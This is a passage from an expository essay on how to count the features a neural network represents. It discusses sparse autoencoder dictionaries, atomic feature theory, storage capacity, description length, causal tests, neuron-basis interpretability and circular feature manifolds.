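A dictionary could contain the *m* most common atoms and make errors only on the rarer ones, so T(m) limits the error of a good dictionary. A dictionary that described a common atom badly would make an error nearly every time that atom occurred, and its total error would exceed this limit.

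To see how much the theorem guarantees, suppose that the shares follow a power law with exponent 2, so that pᵢ is a constant divided by i². T(m) is then roughly the same constant divided by *m*, and the condition becomes

i ≤ √(m/C)

The guarantee covers on the order of √m atoms. Ignoring *C*, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary with 4,096 latents and about 362 for one with 131,072, so making the dictionary 32 times as large adds fewer than 300 atoms. With an exponent of 1.2, the guarantee for 4,096 latents falls to about four atoms. With an exponent of 1 or less, there is no useful guarantee.

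Peng and colleagues call these guarantees fairly weak, and their simulations with known atoms recover many more than the guarantees cover. We also can't easily check whether a trained dictionary meets the theorem's conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether trained dictionaries have the independence that unique recovery requires. It also says the usual encoder is probably too simple to find the best sparse description, even when the dictionary is known.

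### Latents that persist

If larger dictionaries keep the common atoms and add rarer ones, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million vectors from each of two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They used TopK autoencoders, with 32 active latents per text in the smallest dictionaries, rising in steps to 128 in the two largest.

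Latents were paired one-to-one between dictionaries, and a pair counted as a match if the cosine similarity of its decoder columns was at least 0.7. The table shows how many latents had a match in every larger dictionary. The last column compares two Gemini dictionaries of the same size that started from different seeds.

| Dictionary size | Gemini: matched in every larger dictionary | Nemotron: matched in every larger dictionary | Gemini: matched in a second run |
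|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted through five doublings of dictionary size. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger dictionary replaces every broad latent with narrower ones. At 32,768 latents, the Gemini dictionary matched the larger dictionaries almost as well as it matched another dictionary of its own size. Much of the disagreement at that size therefore comes from chance in training, as Paulo and Belrose also found, and relatively little comes from the difference in size.

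The theory also predicts that persistent latents should be the more common ones. This mostly holds in larger dictionaries. In a dictionary of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time, depending on the model and dictionary size. The link is weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both texts. Peng and colleagues divided their data in two ways, at random and by whether a dataset used Wikipedia, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each part and on the full data. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of these dictionaries. For comparison, at most 15% of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) matched, with a median of 1%.

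The comparison with principal components shows that the agreement doesn't follow automatically from similar data. But principal components are an easy standard to beat, because if the data vary almost equally in two directions, a small change in the data can rotate both components a long way. A harder test would check whether sparse autoencoders still agree on artificial data that has clusters or other structure but no atoms. The published simulations all use data with atoms. In one of them, at least 93% of latents persisted when judged by when they fire, even with a stricter threshold. On the same kind of measure, 60% and 66% persisted in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the real models.

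### Broad latents that return

The prediction that a large enough dictionary should contain both broad and narrow features is the one that conflicts most with earlier experience of feature splitting. Peng and colleagues tested it with three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified it and scored that latent on held-out examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

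Some broad latents disappeared and later came back. The table tracks the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" and shows how many words with each longer prefix it detected.

| Dictionary size | Active latents per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

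They explain this by comparing latents to molecules made of atoms. For example, the atoms might be "pet", "cat" and "dog", and each text might mention either a cat or a dog. If a dictionary has only one latent for these atoms, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and it fires on every text. With two latents, the best choices are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so neither fires on every text. With three, each atom can have its own latent, and the "pet" latent fires on every text.

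The last step depends on the same condition as the coloured shapes example. If "pet" and "cat" always occur at full strength, the two combined latents describe every text exactly, and a third would add nothing. The atoms have an advantage only if the strengths vary separately and the autoencoder is allowed to use two latents at once.

In the experiment, Peng and colleagues changed both the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents. When they let the smaller dictionaries also use 128 latents per text, the "a" latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This supports the claim that broad and narrow features can share a dictionary, but it also makes the latent's disappearance and return poor evidence about the effect of size alone.

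The result is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't contain both "dog" and "labrador". That proof depends on the L1 penalty, whereas a TopK autoencoder can use a second latent without an added penalty if it stays within its limit on active latents. Whether the dictionary includes the broad feature therefore still depends on the training objective, even if the network has that feature all along.

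### Firing patterns without unique directions

Hierarchies also break the richness condition, because a text can't activate "labrador" without "dog". Peng and colleagues prove a separate recovery theorem for families of one broad atom and two narrow ones, and it guarantees less. Suppose that atom *j* is active only when atom *i* is. Then for any λ of zero or more,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

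The terms with λ cancel, so both sides give the same vector. The right side subtracts some of the broad direction from the narrow latent's direction, and the broad latent fires more strongly to compensate. Each latent still fires on the same texts, so the data determine when the two features are active but not the narrow one's direction.

Absorption corresponds to a negative λ. At λ = −1, the broad latent's strength is zᵢ − zⱼ, which is zero whenever the two atoms are equally strong. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the narrow atom is sometimes stronger than the broad one, in which case the broad latent would need a negative strength. That assumption would fail if a network never made "labrador" stronger than "dog".

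This ambiguity matters little for counting, because there are two features whatever λ is. It matters more to someone who identifies a feature with a direction, because removing "labrador" from the vector, for instance, would have a different effect for each value of λ.

### How many latents should be active

The recovery principle applies when the dictionary's L0, the number of latents it uses at a time, is right. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested different L0s on artificial data made from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, it learned some mixtures of features but still had many correct latents, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong.

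When L0 is too low, the training objective favours latents that don't match the true features. Suppose that feature A accompanies feature B half the time, that their directions are perpendicular, and that only one latent may fire. A latent pointing exactly at B has no error when B occurs alone and an error of 1 when A is also present, for an average of 0.5. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards A reduces the average to about 0.19, because it then captures part of A. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in their data, where an autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, held to the same limit, had an error of 4.88. They also proved that training moves away from the true features in this situation, even if it starts from them.

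A dictionary's low error at a given sparsity doesn't show that its latents are the right ones. Many published dictionaries are also in doubt. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 below 100 is very common, even for large models, but their own tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B pointed to an L0 of about 200.

Their test uses the average similarity between decoder columns. Latents that mix overlapping sets of features point in more similar directions, so this average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the artificial data. The average also had a clear minimum for Llama 3.2 1B, but for one layer of Gemma 2 2B it stayed low over a wide range. They recommend the test mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

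Allowing more active latents doesn't always make dictionaries agree more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the limit on active latents in TopK autoencoders improved reconstruction but left fewer latents stable across seeds. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 in their dictionaries of 4,096 latents, the share that persisted fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. They take this as support for the common practice of allowing more active latents in larger dictionaries. But it also means that the headline figure of 70% depends partly on the limit they chose.

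The artificial data suggest caution about agreement in general, because if the objective favours a particular mixture of A and B, separate training runs may well all learn that mixture. Agreement is evidence that something in the data influences which features the dictionaries learn, but those features could be molecules.

### What counts as the same atom

The matching threshold makes it hard to tell atoms from molecules. A latent that is an equal mix of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine similarity of about 0.707 with each, just above the threshold of 0.7, so a "blue square" latent in one dictionary could match a "blue" latent in another. The best "ab" latent in the Gemini dictionary of 2,048 fires only on "ab" words, and its direction is mostly that of the later "ab" latent with some of the "a" latent added. It would therefore count as persistent, even though it is a molecule according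 to the theory.

Peng and colleagues break latents down into atoms, using the latents of the largest Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms. One latent in the dictionary of 4,096 fired both on the word "transform" and on a question about whether the Autobots in the Transformers films are stronger than the Decepticons. The largest dictionary had separate latents for the word, the films and electrical transformers. Separating these meanings is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that the largest dictionary's latents are themselves indivisible.

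Leask and colleagues had broken latents down the opposite way, describing the Einstein latent of a large dictionary as a mixture of broader ones like those in small dictionaries. Writing one direction as a mixture of others doesn't show which of them are the atoms. Peng and colleagues would probably reply that large dictionaries still contain molecules when the sparsity is too strict, which is how they explain the many similar latents around the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. In their data, the typical similarity between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.01 in the dictionary of 131,072, though the limit on active latents also doubled.

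Some of the latents without a match may be rare atoms that only one dictionary happened to include, and others may be molecules or arbitrary choices of direction within a shared region. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for a common core when they pooled latents from many runs and built new dictionaries from the stable ones. The dictionaries with more stable latents also reconstructed the activations better, though this doesn't tell us how many of the other latents are real features.

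### Are atoms the joints?

A realist such as Sider wants one list of features to fit the network's own structure better than rival lists do, and the atomic theory specifies what that structure would be. If the postulate is true, the vectors lie on flat sheets, each spanned by K atoms, and the atoms are the lines along which the sheets meet. Most clouds of vectors don't have this structure. If the vectors filled a region of the space, for example, no finite dictionary could describe them all exactly with fewer active latents than there are dimensions. So whether a network has atoms is a fact about the network that doesn't depend on the experimenter's choice of dictionary size.

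The atoms are preferred because they are economical, however, and Carnap thought that economy was a reason to use a language but not evidence about what exists. This objection is weaker here than in the case of three or seven objects, because the sheets would be there whichever dictionary we used. But it has some force as long as no dictionary is exact. If vectors lie only roughly on the sheets, we have to decide how much error to accept for the sake of a shorter description, and different decisions could lead to different lists of features.

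The experiments also don't test whether a network uses its atoms. An embedding is the model's final output, so there are no later layers to use the features. Peng and colleagues suggest the activations inside language models as a natural next test. Most of the earlier negative results, including those of Leask and colleagues, come from these activations, so they don't directly contradict the findings on embeddings. Even the largest dictionaries in these experiments are assumed to be incomplete, and none is a set of canonical units.

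If atoms belong to the world that texts describe, different models should share them. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* includes this as a separate prediction. Peng and colleagues compared two models' dictionaries of 131,072 latents each and found about 11,000 latents that fire on much the same texts in both models, with a correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, there were about 27,000, including latents for trade tariffs, telescopes and trigonometric half-angle identities. This overlap is impressive for models with different designs, but even the larger number is only about a fifth of each dictionary.

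The theory assumes that there is a total number of atoms, M, but no experiment has measured it. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate definition of atoms and its own proof that autoencoders can find them, and the two definitions might not give the same total. If every persistent latent in the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents were a different atom, the model would have at least 15,881 atoms. A stricter threshold would lower that figure, and larger dictionaries may well raise it.

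## Counting by storage capacity, description length or causal effect

Without a measured total of atoms, researchers might still derive a number of features from a layer's storage capacity, the shortest description of its activations, or a test of which latents affect the output. None of these methods requires choosing a dictionary size by hand, though each requires other choices.

### How many features a layer can hold

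Interference limits how many features a layer can store in superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, work out the limit. They consider a layer with *d* dimensions and *m* features, at most *k* of them active at once, with strengths zᵢ between −1 and 1. As in the atomic theory, each feature has a direction aᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum

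x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

A later layer reads feature *i* with a linear probe bᵢ, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over the other active features

The first term should be close to zᵢ, and the rest is interference. Garg and colleagues require the total error to stay below a tolerance *e* for every feature and every combination of at most *k* active features.

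One way to achieve this is to use each feature's own direction as its probe, with unit-length directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. If the dot product of any two directions is smaller than t = e/k, then k active features can cause an error of at most k × e/k = e.

We can choose the directions at random, setting each of a direction's *d* entries to +1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin. The chance that a given pair of directions has a product larger than *t* is at most 2exp(−dt²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds *t* is less than m² exp(−dt²/2). If *m* is no more than exp(dt²/4), that chance is less than 1, so a suitable set of *m* directions exists.

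For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives very different numbers depending on *k*:

| Features active at once (k) | Largest product allowed (t) | Features guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | About 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 0.125 | About 9 million |
| 8 | 0.0625 | About 55 |

The last number is lower than the layer's 4,096 dimensions. The layer could store that many features at right angles with no interference, so for *k* = 8 this argument is too weak to be useful. To guarantee room for 9 million features with eight active, we would need 16,384 dimensions, four times as many as with four active. In general, this construction needs on the order of k² log m dimensions.

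A cleverer arrangement can't do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that any scheme with linear probes needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Their proof uses the table of all the products bᵢ · aⱼ. The entries on its diagonal must be close to 1, and by a known theorem, such a table needs many dimensions if all the other entries are very small. So if the layer has too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interfere. By a theorem about graphs, some feature then has at least 2*k* others interfering with it. At least *k* of these push its reading in the same direction, and when they are all active, the error exceeds the tolerance.

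The limit is much looser if we allow any method of reading. In compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from few measurements, one can choose the list of strengths with the smallest total from all those that would produce a given vector. This recovers the right list with only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Leaving out constant factors, eight active features out of 9 million would need 111 dimensions, compared with 1,024 for k² log m.

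A single layer of a network can't carry out such a search. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function such as ReLU to the linear probe doesn't raise the capacity appreciably. Several layers in a row might read features in more complicated ways, but how much capacity that would add is an open question. A layer's capacity therefore depends partly on how its features are read.

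The layer's capacity is also far larger if rare misreadings are allowed. The theorem covers the worst combination of features, in which all the interference pushes the same way, but positive and negative interference usually cancel. With eight random directions active at full strength in 4,096 dimensions, the interference with another feature is typically about 0.04. If we require only that nearly all combinations be readable, the layer has room for a billion features, with fewer than one combination in a quintillion misread.

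A harder problem with counting features this way is that *k* depends on what counts as a feature. In the example of the coloured shapes, two features are active on each image if we count colours and shapes, but only one if we count combinations. We need to know which list is right before we can use the formula. Even with a definite *k*, the formula gives only the number of features a layer could store, and a network with room for 9 million features might use a few thousand.

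Garg and colleagues show that two different features can have almost the same direction, as long as each feature's probe is nearly at right angles to the other feature's direction. For example, we can add one large vector to every direction and another to every probe without making the features much harder to read. Researchers who compare lists by matching latents on the angle between their decoder columns could then mistake two features for one. This can't happen if all directions and probes have length close to one and the tolerance is small, but a network doesn't have to meet those conditions.

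### The shortest description

Another approach is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activation vectors. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each vector, specifies which latents are active and how strongly. Their rule, the minimum description length principle, is to choose the autoencoder with the shortest total message among those whose error is below a fixed tolerance.

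If L0 latents out of *D* are active and each strength takes *B* bits, the message for one vector has a length of at most roughly

L0 × (B + log₂D)

The term log₂*D* is the number of bits needed to identify one latent out of *D*. A published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token if each active latent's strength takes 7 bits. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The reported figure for this dictionary is 13,993 bits, but the paper's formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405. The comparison slightly favors the real dictionary, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the other two methods lose nothing.

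Unlike the sparsity penalty, this rule penalizes larger dictionaries. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 latents would add one bit to the code that identifies each active latent. The larger dictionary would give a shorter message only if it reduced the number of active latents from 65 to about 62 or fewer without raising the error.

The bits needed to send the dictionary also matter, even though we send it only once. Suppose that each activation vector from a billion tokens had its own latent. Naming one latent and its strength would take only about 37 bits, far fewer than 1,405. But each latent's column has 768 entries, so at 8 bits per entry the dictionary would take over 6,000 bits per token. Counting the dictionary therefore rules out giving each data point its own latent, which Dorrell found to be optimal under an L1 penalty.

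Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their rule on a standard set of handwritten digit images, comparing autoencoders with similar reconstruction error but different sizes and sparsities. Wide, sparse dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, while narrow, dense ones had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that many digits share. They also report that in earlier experiments by Bricken and colleagues on artificial data, a related measure changed direction at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features.

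This is the most promising of the counting rules so far, since it finds a definite optimum between too few latents and too many. It also gives a reason for or against combined latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have one latent for A and one for B, or three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has fewer active latents on average, so a rule based on sparsity always prefers it. Description length prefers it only when A and B occur together often enough. If each feature is present 10% of the time, the costs are as follows:

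| How often both occur | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B are independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

So the number of features depends on the data as well as on the network. If we ran the same network on text in which A and B rarely occurred together, the best description would have two latents instead of three.

### The choice of a code

In the coloured-shapes example, the code determines which dictionary gives the shorter total description. If all nine combinations are equally common, naming one of three colours takes log₂3 bits, or about 1.58, and so does naming one of three shapes, for a total of 3.17. Naming one of nine combinations also takes 3.17 bits (log₂9), so the dictionary of six gives the shorter total description because it has fewer columns to send. If instead the code allows any two of the six latents, including two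 colours, there are 15 possible pairs, and naming one takes 3.91 bits. The dictionary of nine then gives the shorter total description once there are enough images for the bits saved on them to exceed the bits needed to send its extra columns.

When some combinations are more common than others, the number of images can determine which list gives the shorter description, even if the network is exactly the same. Suppose that half of the images are blue squares and the other eight combinations are equally common. With short code words for common items, naming the combination takes 2.5 bits on average, and naming the colour and shape separately takes 2.66. The list of nine needs three extra columns, which take 144 bits at 8 bits per entry in a six-dimensional space. If we leave out the bits needed to describe the frequencies, the list of six gives the shorter total description for fewer than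 about 900 images, and the list of nine does for more.

But we could also keep the six latents and make the code for the shape depend on the colour, so that "square" gets a very short code word when the colour is blue. This also takes 2.5 bits, so the list of six is again the better choice. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend a similar method for hierarchies. They suggest sending "animal" first, and then whether it is a bird only if an animal is present, instead of using one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Both schemes use two latents, but the one they suggest always takes fewer bits and keeps the broad latent that the L1 penalty would remove.

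A defender of the rule could reply that we should use the best possible code. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of a dataset's shortest description by at most a fixed amount, however large the dataset. But that amount can easily be larger than the difference between two good dictionaries, and the shortest program might not contain anything that looks like a list of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this second problem by allowing only explanations in which we can understand each latent, or each small family of latents, separately from the rest. That requirement is sensible for interpretability, but it comes from our needs and not from the network.

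Researchers must also choose the tolerance for error and the precision of each number. For the handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues fixed a particular error and used about 5 bits for each strength. A stricter tolerance would presumably require more latents, more active latents or both, and the principle doesn't determine how strict the tolerance should be.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is really present in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every element. The main example is a picture of a bar code made of black and white dots, with some of the dots changed at random. One person might describe the picture as a bar code plus a list of the dots that don't fit. Another might find a more complicated pattern that leaves fewer exceptions. Both descriptions can be much shorter than the full list of dots, and Dennett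 thought there might be no further fact about which pattern is the real one.

This supports a moderate view of dictionaries. If a dictionary compresses the activations a great deal, it captures something real, because most possible sets of vectors can't compress them like that. But two dictionaries can both do this, one with fewer latents and more error, the other with more latents and less error. The minimum description length principle goes further than Dennett did, because it favors whichever dictionary gives the shorter total description. If one dictionary saves hundreds of bits per token under every reasonable code, it would be strange to call the other equally good, but a saving of a hundredth of a bit gives us little reason to prefer it.

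### Counting only what changes the output

Storage capacity and description length do not measure how the network uses its activations. A direction might be easy to read and help compress the data without affecting the network's output. If a feature must contribute to the network's computation, we should not count such directions.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) built this idea into training. An ordinary autoencoder learns to copy the activation vector, whereas theirs learns to keep the language model's predictions the same when its reconstruction replaces that vector and the remaining layers are run. The training objective still includes a sparsity penalty, but it doesn't reward reconstructing anything that doesn't affect the predictions.

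The danger is that the reconstruction could produce the right predictions in the wrong way, by using later layers differently from how the model normally uses them. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version that had to match the activations in all the later layers. They compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, starting each dictionary with 46,080 latents and counting those that fired at least once on 500,000 tokens. In the middle of the network, they picked three dictionaries that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

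| Training goal | Active latents per token | Latents that ever fired |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activations | 69.4 | About 26,000 |
| Keep the predictions | 27.5 | About 22,000 |
| Keep the predictions and later activations | 36.8 | About 15,000 |

The third dictionary explains the model's behaviour at least as well as the first with 11,000 fewer latents. This is good evidence that ordinary dictionaries use many of their latents for patterns in the data that have little effect on the model's behaviour. The reduction in latents also appeared near the start and the end of the network.

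But it isn't evidence that GPT-2 small has 15,000 features at that layer. When Braun and colleagues compared dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents, the one trained only to keep the predictions had more working latents than the ordinary one, about 25,000 compared with 21,000. They could also reduce the number of working latents in any of the dictionaries by raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Up to a point, this reduced performance only slightly.

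The dictionaries trained only on predictions also varied greatly with the training seed, so many different lists of features can evidently produce the same output. Requiring the dictionaries to match later activations made them much more consistent, so a computation's intermediate steps seem to narrow down the list more than its result does. Someone who wants to count by causal effect therefore has to say whether the effects that matter are those on the final prediction or those on every layer along the way.

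Even with that settled, a causal test is better at excluding directions than at choosing between lists of the remaining ones. Take the neuron that computes ReLU(blue + square − 1). On a blue square, the neuron's output changes if we remove "blue" from the activation vector, if we remove "square", or if we remove the component along the "blue square" direction. All three directions pass the test, so it doesn't determine whether to count one feature, two or three.

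Counting by causal effect can also miss features that have a backup. Suppose a network stores "blue" along two directions, and a later neuron outputs the larger of the two values. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both does. If we test the directions one at a time, we will conclude that neither is a feature.

### What a latent's weights reveal

A latent's weights can also help predict its effects before any experiment. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply each latent's weights by those of the language model to find out which tokens would make the latent fire, which next tokens it promotes, and how it influences the next layer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. They then switch off some latents to check the predictions.

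They call a latent "semantic" if the tokens it is most strongly tied to form a coherent group, such as "trust", "distrust" and "trusted". The tokens must be similar in spelling and in the model's representation of them, and the latent's influence must be concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about 24% of latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and about 26% in those for Gemma 2 9B were semantic, judged by the tokens they promote.

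Liu and Deng's experiments on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B support the method. They paired each semantic latent with one that failed the test but fired at the same position and had a direction of similar length. Switching off the semantic latent had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

But we can't get the number of features by taking a quarter of the dictionary. All three measures vary smoothly, with no natural gap between passing and failing latents, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the middle value for one chosen layer. The pattern across layers stayed much the same when they moved the cutoffs, but moving them changes the share of latents that pass. The method also starts from a finished dictionary, so any total it gives depends on how many latents that dictionary has.

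The other three quarters of the latents also have effects. Some direct attention to particular tokens without being tied to any recognisable word, and switching these off changed the model's attention far more than switching off comparable latents did. The relevant kind of effect also changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any latents in the early layers promote a coherent group of tokens, but many respond to one, and in the late layers the reverse is true. Counting only one of these effects would therefore yield almost no features at one end of the network.

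### Back to neurons

If features were neurons, we could count them from the network's design. But in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, so they turned to sparse autoencoders. Several groups have questioned this conclusion in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace the parts of a network that cause particular behaviours.

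In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the best-known examples of superposition were misread. In one, a car feature in an image model seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find this example, thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, but now says nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so even on this view we have to decide whether a neuron with a different job on each side is one unit or two.

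Cammarata adds that the 90% depends on what we view as "one thing", for example on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about whether a neuron has a single or mixed meaning. They instead describe each neuron by the computations it takes part in, and find that most neurons have either one such role or one that matters far more than the others.

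A neuron with several roles can still be easy to understand if it performs them at different times. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This makes neurons much more useful as units of explanation than researchers had thought. But the number of neurons can still differ from the number of concepts, since one neuron can contribute to several concepts and one fact can involve many neurons.

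"Neuron" does meet Frege's requirements for counting. Each neuron has a definite place in the network, half a neuron is not a neuron, and no choice of autoencoder changes the total. But the network's designers chose that total, much as an experimenter chooses the size of a dictionary. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version might have one neuron for cars in general where a larger one has neurons for many kinds of car. So the splitting that researchers see in larger dictionaries also happens in larger networks, although there the finer units are part of the computation itself, not just part of a tool for describing it.

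We could count only the neurons that matter for a given input, but then we have to decide how much error to accept. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's specialised blocks, and its loss (the usual measure of prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same limit on error to measure how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

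Counting neurons also leaves out much of what dictionaries describe. Braun and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the vectors that GPT-2 small passes from one layer to the next, which aren't the outputs of any single set of neurons. Each layer adds to these vectors, so a direction in them can combine the contributions of many neurons. If later layers use such a direction as a unit, a complete list of neurons won't list it separately.

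## Features that vary continuously

All of these counting rules assume that features are separate items, each with its own direction or neuron. But networks seem to represent some things along a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. In the best-known example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and does the same with the months of the year (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

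Engels and colleagues count such a circle as one two-dimensional feature because it can't be split into simpler ones. A feature can be split if its parts can vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or if no two of them can apply at once, like breeds of dog. The two coordinates of a point on a circle, cos θ and sin θ, meet neither condition. Knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both are nonzero at nearly every point.

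Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how closely each candidate fits. They grouped the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters, and the weekday cluster ranked ninth and the month cluster 28th. They acknowledge that how hard a feature is to break up may be subjective.

There is good evidence that some models use these circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is". In the early layers at least, when Engels and colleagues moved the point on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only eight questions correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

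### Covering a circle with straight directions

A latent has only one direction, so a dictionary has to cover a circle with several latents. Suppose that the circle has radius 1 and is centred on the baseline *b*, that *n* latents point to evenly spaced places on it, and that only one may be active at a time. If a point is at an angle φ from the nearest latent's direction, the best reconstruction is cos φ times that direction. The squared error is

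1 − cos²φ = sin²φ

The worst case is a point halfway between two latents, where φ = π/n.

| Latents (n) | Angle from the worst point to the nearest latent | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.5 |
| 7 | 25.7° | 0.19 |
| 12 | 15° | 0.067 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.017 |
| 100 | 1.8° | 0.001 |

If the largest error we will accept is *e*, we need about π/√e latents. Keeping the error to 1% takes 32 latents, and keeping it to 0.01% takes 315. No finite number removes the error completely, so the number of latents depends on our tolerance as well as on the circle.

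If two latents may be active at once, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart are enough. Every point on the circle then lies between two of them, and some mixture of those two reproduces it exactly. Rotating all three together by any angle would work just as well, so the circle determines how many latents we need but not which ones.

An L1 penalty removes even this stopping point, because it penalises total activation, which more latents can reduce. Halfway between two of the three latents, both have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. With 24 latents, the total at a halfway point is only about 1.01. Every point on the circle lies on its own ray from the centre, so by Dorrell's argument the ideal dictionary would have a latent for each point.

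However, the gains soon become tiny. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on points from a circle. With more latents, each covered a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly, but the loss levelled off after a few dozen latents.

Michaud and colleagues worried that a common manifold, such as a curve, could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. They simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents for data with one very common manifold and many separate features. If the benefit of each extra latent for the manifold shrinks slowly enough, the best dictionary represents only 3 million features and uses the other 97 million or so latents for the manifold. Counting latents would then overestimate the number of features more than thirtyfold.

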